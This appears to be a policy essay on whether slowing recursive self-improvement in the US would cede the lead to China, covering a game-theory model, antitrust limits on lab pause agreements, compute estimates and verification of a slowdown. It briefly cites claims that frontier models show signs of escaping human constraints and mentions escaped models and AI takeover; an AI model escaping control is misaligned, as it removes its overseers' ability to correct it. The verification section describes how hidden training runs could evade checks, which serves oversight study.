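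## Whether slowing down would hand the lead to a rival

A waiting period or compute cap in American law would bind only American labs. The usual objection is that a less careful rival would carry on and take the lead. Labs say this about each other, and governments say it about other countries. Whether it is a good reason to go ahead depends mostly on how dangerous recursive self-improvement (RSI) is, and on whether two attempts are more dangerous than one.

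### The race as a game

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) analyses the choice of whether to slow down as a simple game. Conitzer had attended an AI safety event in October where some people called the race a prisoner's dilemma and others disagreed.

Two players, which could be labs or countries, each choose whether to start RSI. Starting is worth 1 to the player who starts and nothing to the other. It also does expected damage *r* to each player, equal to the chance of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do to that player. If that harm is 100 times the value of success, a 0.75 per cent chance of disaster makes *r* = 0.75.

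Conitzer first assumes that two attempts do twice as much damage as one. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff, then B's.

| | B starts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | 1 − 2*r*, 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r*, −*r* |
| A waits | −*r*, 1 − *r* | 0, 0 |

When *r* = 0.75, A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. If B waits, A gets 0.25 by starting and 0 by waiting. If B starts, A gets −0.5 by starting and −0.75 by waiting. A does better by starting in both cases, and so does B. They therefore both start and get −0.5 each, although each would have got 0 if neither had started.

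The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma if the risk, *r*, is much lower or higher. Starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the other does. At *r* = 0.25, both players start and both gain. At *r* = 1.5, a player loses by starting, even if the rival has already started, so both should wait.

Conitzer then assumes that a second attempt adds no damage. This would be true if RSI either always ended in disaster or never did, whoever tried it. At *r* = 1.5, A should still wait if B waits. But if B starts, A gets −0.5 by starting and −1.5 by waiting, so A should start too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the house may burn down whatever the other does, so the other might as well enjoy candles too.

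| Expected damage *r* | Best choice if damage adds up | Best choice if a second attempt adds none |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Start, and both gain | Start, and both gain |
| 0.5 to 1 | Start, though both would prefer that neither did | Start, and both gain |
| Above 1 | Wait, whatever the other does | Do what the other does |

The argument that someone will build it anyway therefore depends on a second attempt adding little risk. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere between his two assumptions. He also finds it odd that anyone would light the first candle at *r* = 1.5, and his best explanation is habit. The neighbours have always lit small candles safely, so they keep lighting candles even when the shop has only very large ones. Labs that are used to racing each other with weaker models could likewise begin RSI out of habit.

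The game leaves out the harm of being the only player left behind. Suppose a player who waits while the other starts loses an extra 1. At *r* = 1.5, with damage adding up, a player whose rival has started then gets −2 by starting and −2.5 by waiting. Fear of falling behind can therefore make a player join a race it would not have started.

The players may also disagree about *r*, and nobody can measure it. At the October event, Conitzer's working group tried to list the conditions under which RSI would make sense. Some people wanted better cybersecurity first, while others wanted to be sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that they had imagined completely different outcomes. A player who believes *r* is 0.25 will start RSI regardless of what the others believe, so the least worried player can decide for everyone.

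### Why the labs cannot simply agree

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which every player gains by breaking its word, so an agreement needs penalties. Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. That kind of assurance would be enough in a stag hunt, where no lab gains by breaking the agreement while the others keep it. But Anthropic seems to fear a prisoner's dilemma, since it calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous".

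Appeals without penalties have a poor record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the appeal, but no lab paused (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

A binding agreement between the labs might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they automatically condemn some kinds, such as agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead thinks a joint pause could fall into this category. Courts might not accept safety as a defense. When an engineers' association argued that competing on price would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Act.

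A lab that pauses alone makes no agreement and runs little legal risk. Labs could also each hire the same auditor to test their models and tell them when to pause. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct agreement, though still risky. Whatever makes a pause work, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, also helps prove that the labs made an agreement. According to Just Security, the law is so unclear that company lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other labs, even about security problems.

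In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Within days, on 18 September, four paying customers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that they had agreed to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the customers want an injunction and triple damages, and that they rely on public statements and press reports instead of leaked documents. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Altman had said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, and a colleague confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks.

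The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for rules, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The case may fail, since several executives praising the same idea is much weaker grounds for a suit than a deal with terms, but any company lawyer can see how little it took to prompt a lawsuit.

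An antitrust exemption for AI companies looks unlikely. Senators tried to add a narrow one to the annual defence bill earlier in 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has since said that "there is no world" in which he would agree to one. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that in his personal opinion everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

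Antitrust experts are less hostile to cooperation but mostly agree about the exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of specialists, the most common answer was that the labs need no exemption but that guidance from the enforcement agencies would help. One respondent said industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Guidance would reassure the labs about federal enforcement, but it would not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

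A statute would solve most of these problems. If Congress ordered the labs to slow down, obeying would not be a conspiracy, as Felstead points out. The statute would also supply the penalties needed to keep labs from defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. The antitrust problem is therefore a good reason for the government to limit the pace of AI development rather than leave the labs to race.

### How large the American lead is

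Congress can end the race between American labs but not the one with China. The columnist Marc Thiessen argues against slowing down in *The AI danger that matters most?* (2026), quoting Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril. Brose argues that if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles during the Cold War, the United States could have caught up by building more. But if better AI builds better AI, he says, a country that falls behind may never catch up. Anduril sells AI weapons, so Brose has an interest in the race, but his reasoning follows directly from the idea of an intelligence explosion.

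The United States is currently ahead, so the risk of slowing down depends on how much of its lead that would use up. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates the lead at six to nine months, and Lifland and colleagues estimate about four to eight. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would use up part of that lead by delaying full automation of AI research by about two months. A 15 per cent cap on research compute might delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which is longer than either estimate of the lead.

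In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, October 2026), Parrack argues that the real US advantage over China is computing power, and that counting months is the wrong way to measure the lead. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Other estimates are somewhat lower: Wang's is about seven times, and RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77 per cent of the total and China 12 per cent, a ratio of a little over six.

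Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. He thinks this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root, because experiments run side by side overlap and some have to wait for others. The American lab could match its rival's research speed with less than a third of its chips and use the rest for customers, safety and security.

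His figures can be used to test the 15 per cent cap roughly. Suppose both labs now use 64 per cent of their computing for capabilities research, as in Larsen and Dean's example. If the Chinese lab has 1 unit of computing and the American lab has 3.5, the Chinese lab uses 0.64 units for research, and the American lab would use about 0.53 under the cap. By the square-root rule, the American lab's research would be about 9 per cent slower than its rival's, and a six-month lead would last about five years. This ignores any difference in the quality of their models, but it suggests that a strict cap might not reverse the lead quickly.

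The United States' advantage is larger in using AI than in improving it. If China spent half its computing on research and the United States spent the same amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left and China 0.5, giving the United States 17 times as much for other uses, such as running AI workers in the economy or defending computer systems. Parrack also argues that a steady pace might slow development only slightly, since OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to forced pauses and a cancelled release.

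### Why slowing down at home also slows China

Chinese labs are only months behind American ones, which is surprising if American labs do research almost twice as fast. Copying probably explains much of this. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies use methods discovered in America and train their models on the answers of American models, which is called distillation. If American labs slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models and worse methods to copy. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if American progress stopped completely.

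The risk of theft strengthens the case for slowing down, because anyone who steals a model's weights has the model, however long it took to build. Parrack notes that the labs are not on course to withstand a foreign government's spies, so if a lab rushed to build a superhuman model, China might get it too. Slowing research while rushing to improve security could give the United States a larger lead when it matters most. But this works only if labs use the time to improve security, and a cap on research compute alone would not make them do that.

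### The strongest case against slowing down alone

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China could match the Americans by pooling enough chips in a single lab, regardless of how many chips each country has in total. When the largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips, the paper judged that China had enough for a run of that size and might keep up for some time as clusters grew. By 2030, however, a single frontier model may require millions of chips.

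The result of the rough test would change considerably if China pooled its computing in one lab. Suppose that lab had all of China's computing and the leading American lab had a quarter of America's, which would be 2.25 times as much as the Chinese lab had. Under a 15 per cent cap, the American lab's research would be about 27 per cent slower than its rival's, and a six-month lead would disappear in a little under two years. Parrack lists pooling among the ways his argument could fail.

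He also lists the failure of export controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that they will largely fail on their own, partly because of smuggling. Anthropic wants the government to tighten them and disrupt distillation, because it thinks China could otherwise catch up by 2028. Software could also reduce the advantage. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a lab with good enough methods may need less computing power than outsiders had assumed.

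The United States could speed up again if China came close. Lifland and colleagues rely on this, and it is a good answer if the government notices in time. But a Chinese lab could automate its research in secret, just as an American one could. If Brose is right that self-improvement makes a lead permanent, the United States might be unable to catch up if it noticed a few months late.

It therefore seems that the United States could wait a few months without losing its lead, if it also made security much better. A long halt by the United States alone seems likely to hand the lead to a rival, and few of those who want to slow down propose one as a lasting solution. Lifland and colleagues think domestic limits could gain about a year at most, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

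### What checking a slowdown would require

An agreement with China would need inspectors or instruments that both countries trusted. Anthropic writes that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Satellites can photograph both silos and data centres, but a silo has one purpose and stays where it is, while a photograph of a data centre doesn't show what its chips are doing. An operator can use software to switch those chips from serving customers to training a model.

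A hidden run need not be enormous. If each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for chips from a few years ago, 10,000 of them could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 290 days. A lab might gain even more by cheating on research. By the square-root rule, a lab that secretly kept a twentieth of its research computing would still work at about 22 per cent of its old speed.

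*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) sorts the ways to verify a slowdown by whether a government can use them alone or needs the other side's cooperation. It would make sense to count the chips first, starting from manufacturing and sales records, since few companies can make advanced chips. Inspectors would then visit data centres to check that the chips were where their owners said. Finally, someone would have to monitor what the chips were doing, for instance by auditing the logs that Larsen and Dean want labs to keep.

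| Method | What it could establish | What exists in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity use | Where large data centres are | Available now, without the other side's consent |
| Chip counts | How many chips a country has, and where | Partial sales and export records, weakened by smuggling |
| Location checks on chips | Whether exported chips have moved | Technically possible; a bill to require them was before Congress in April |
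| Data-centre inspections | Whether declared chips are present | No arrangement between the United States and China |
| Monitoring of research compute | How much computing goes to improving AI | Labs can log their own jobs; no routine outside audit |
| Chips restricted to running models | That a data centre cannot train new ones | A proposal |

Existing verification methods can find a large data centre but cannot show that research there has stopped. Auditing American labs would be useful practice for verifying an agreement with China, but China would have no reason to trust auditors who answered only to the US government. Each government might therefore demand more access to the other's labs than it would need to its own, and inspectors could see trade secrets or military work.

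Lifland and colleagues think the two countries could set up reliable checks fairly quickly if they prepared, for example by adapting data centres so they could run models but not train them. Without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while to prove that it had stopped. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement, but warns that such verification systems took decades to build. Governments could begin testing the methods before agreeing on any limit.

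### Where diplomacy stands

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Such a channel could stop one side from mistaking an escaped model for an attack.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US,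 China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026).

China's official thinking may be changing. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026), an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative publication. In Conitzer's game, a Chinese leadership that believed this would put *r* well above 1 and would have its own reasons to wait. But an essay is weak evidence of what the leadership will do, because publishing one doesn't commit it to act.

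Britain has come closest to naming RSI as the problem. Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned on 30 November of a possible tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026), the Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The G20 includes the United States and China, which makes it a better forum than a group of like-minded countries.

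A week earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had given countries a year to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have already signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November 2026).

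| Initiative | Does it address RSI? | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Not specifically, as far as either side has announced | No limits on either country |
| Shenzhen talks | Only through the general principle of human control | No; the two sides published no joint terms |
| Qiushi essay | Yes, as a warning about an intelligence explosion | No |
| Manchester Compact | Yes, in Burnham's reasons for it; it has no agreed text | No; Britain has yet to negotiate it |
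| UN Secretary-General's call | Not specifically | No |
| Paris Call | Not directly; it covers testing and incidents | No deadlines or common risk limits |

A deal that limited RSI would have to give China a reason to accept it. If the United States and China slowed down equally, China would stay behind. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in Lawfare's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not agree to be second permanently. They say the United States should be ready to threaten China's progress if it refuses a deal. That might persuade China to negotiate, but it could also convince Beijing that the Americans care more about staying ahead than about safety.

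Both countries would also keep accumulating chips while they held back their research. Lifland and colleagues warn that if the agreement then collapsed, each side could turn all its chips to research at once, and the race would restart at a much higher speed.
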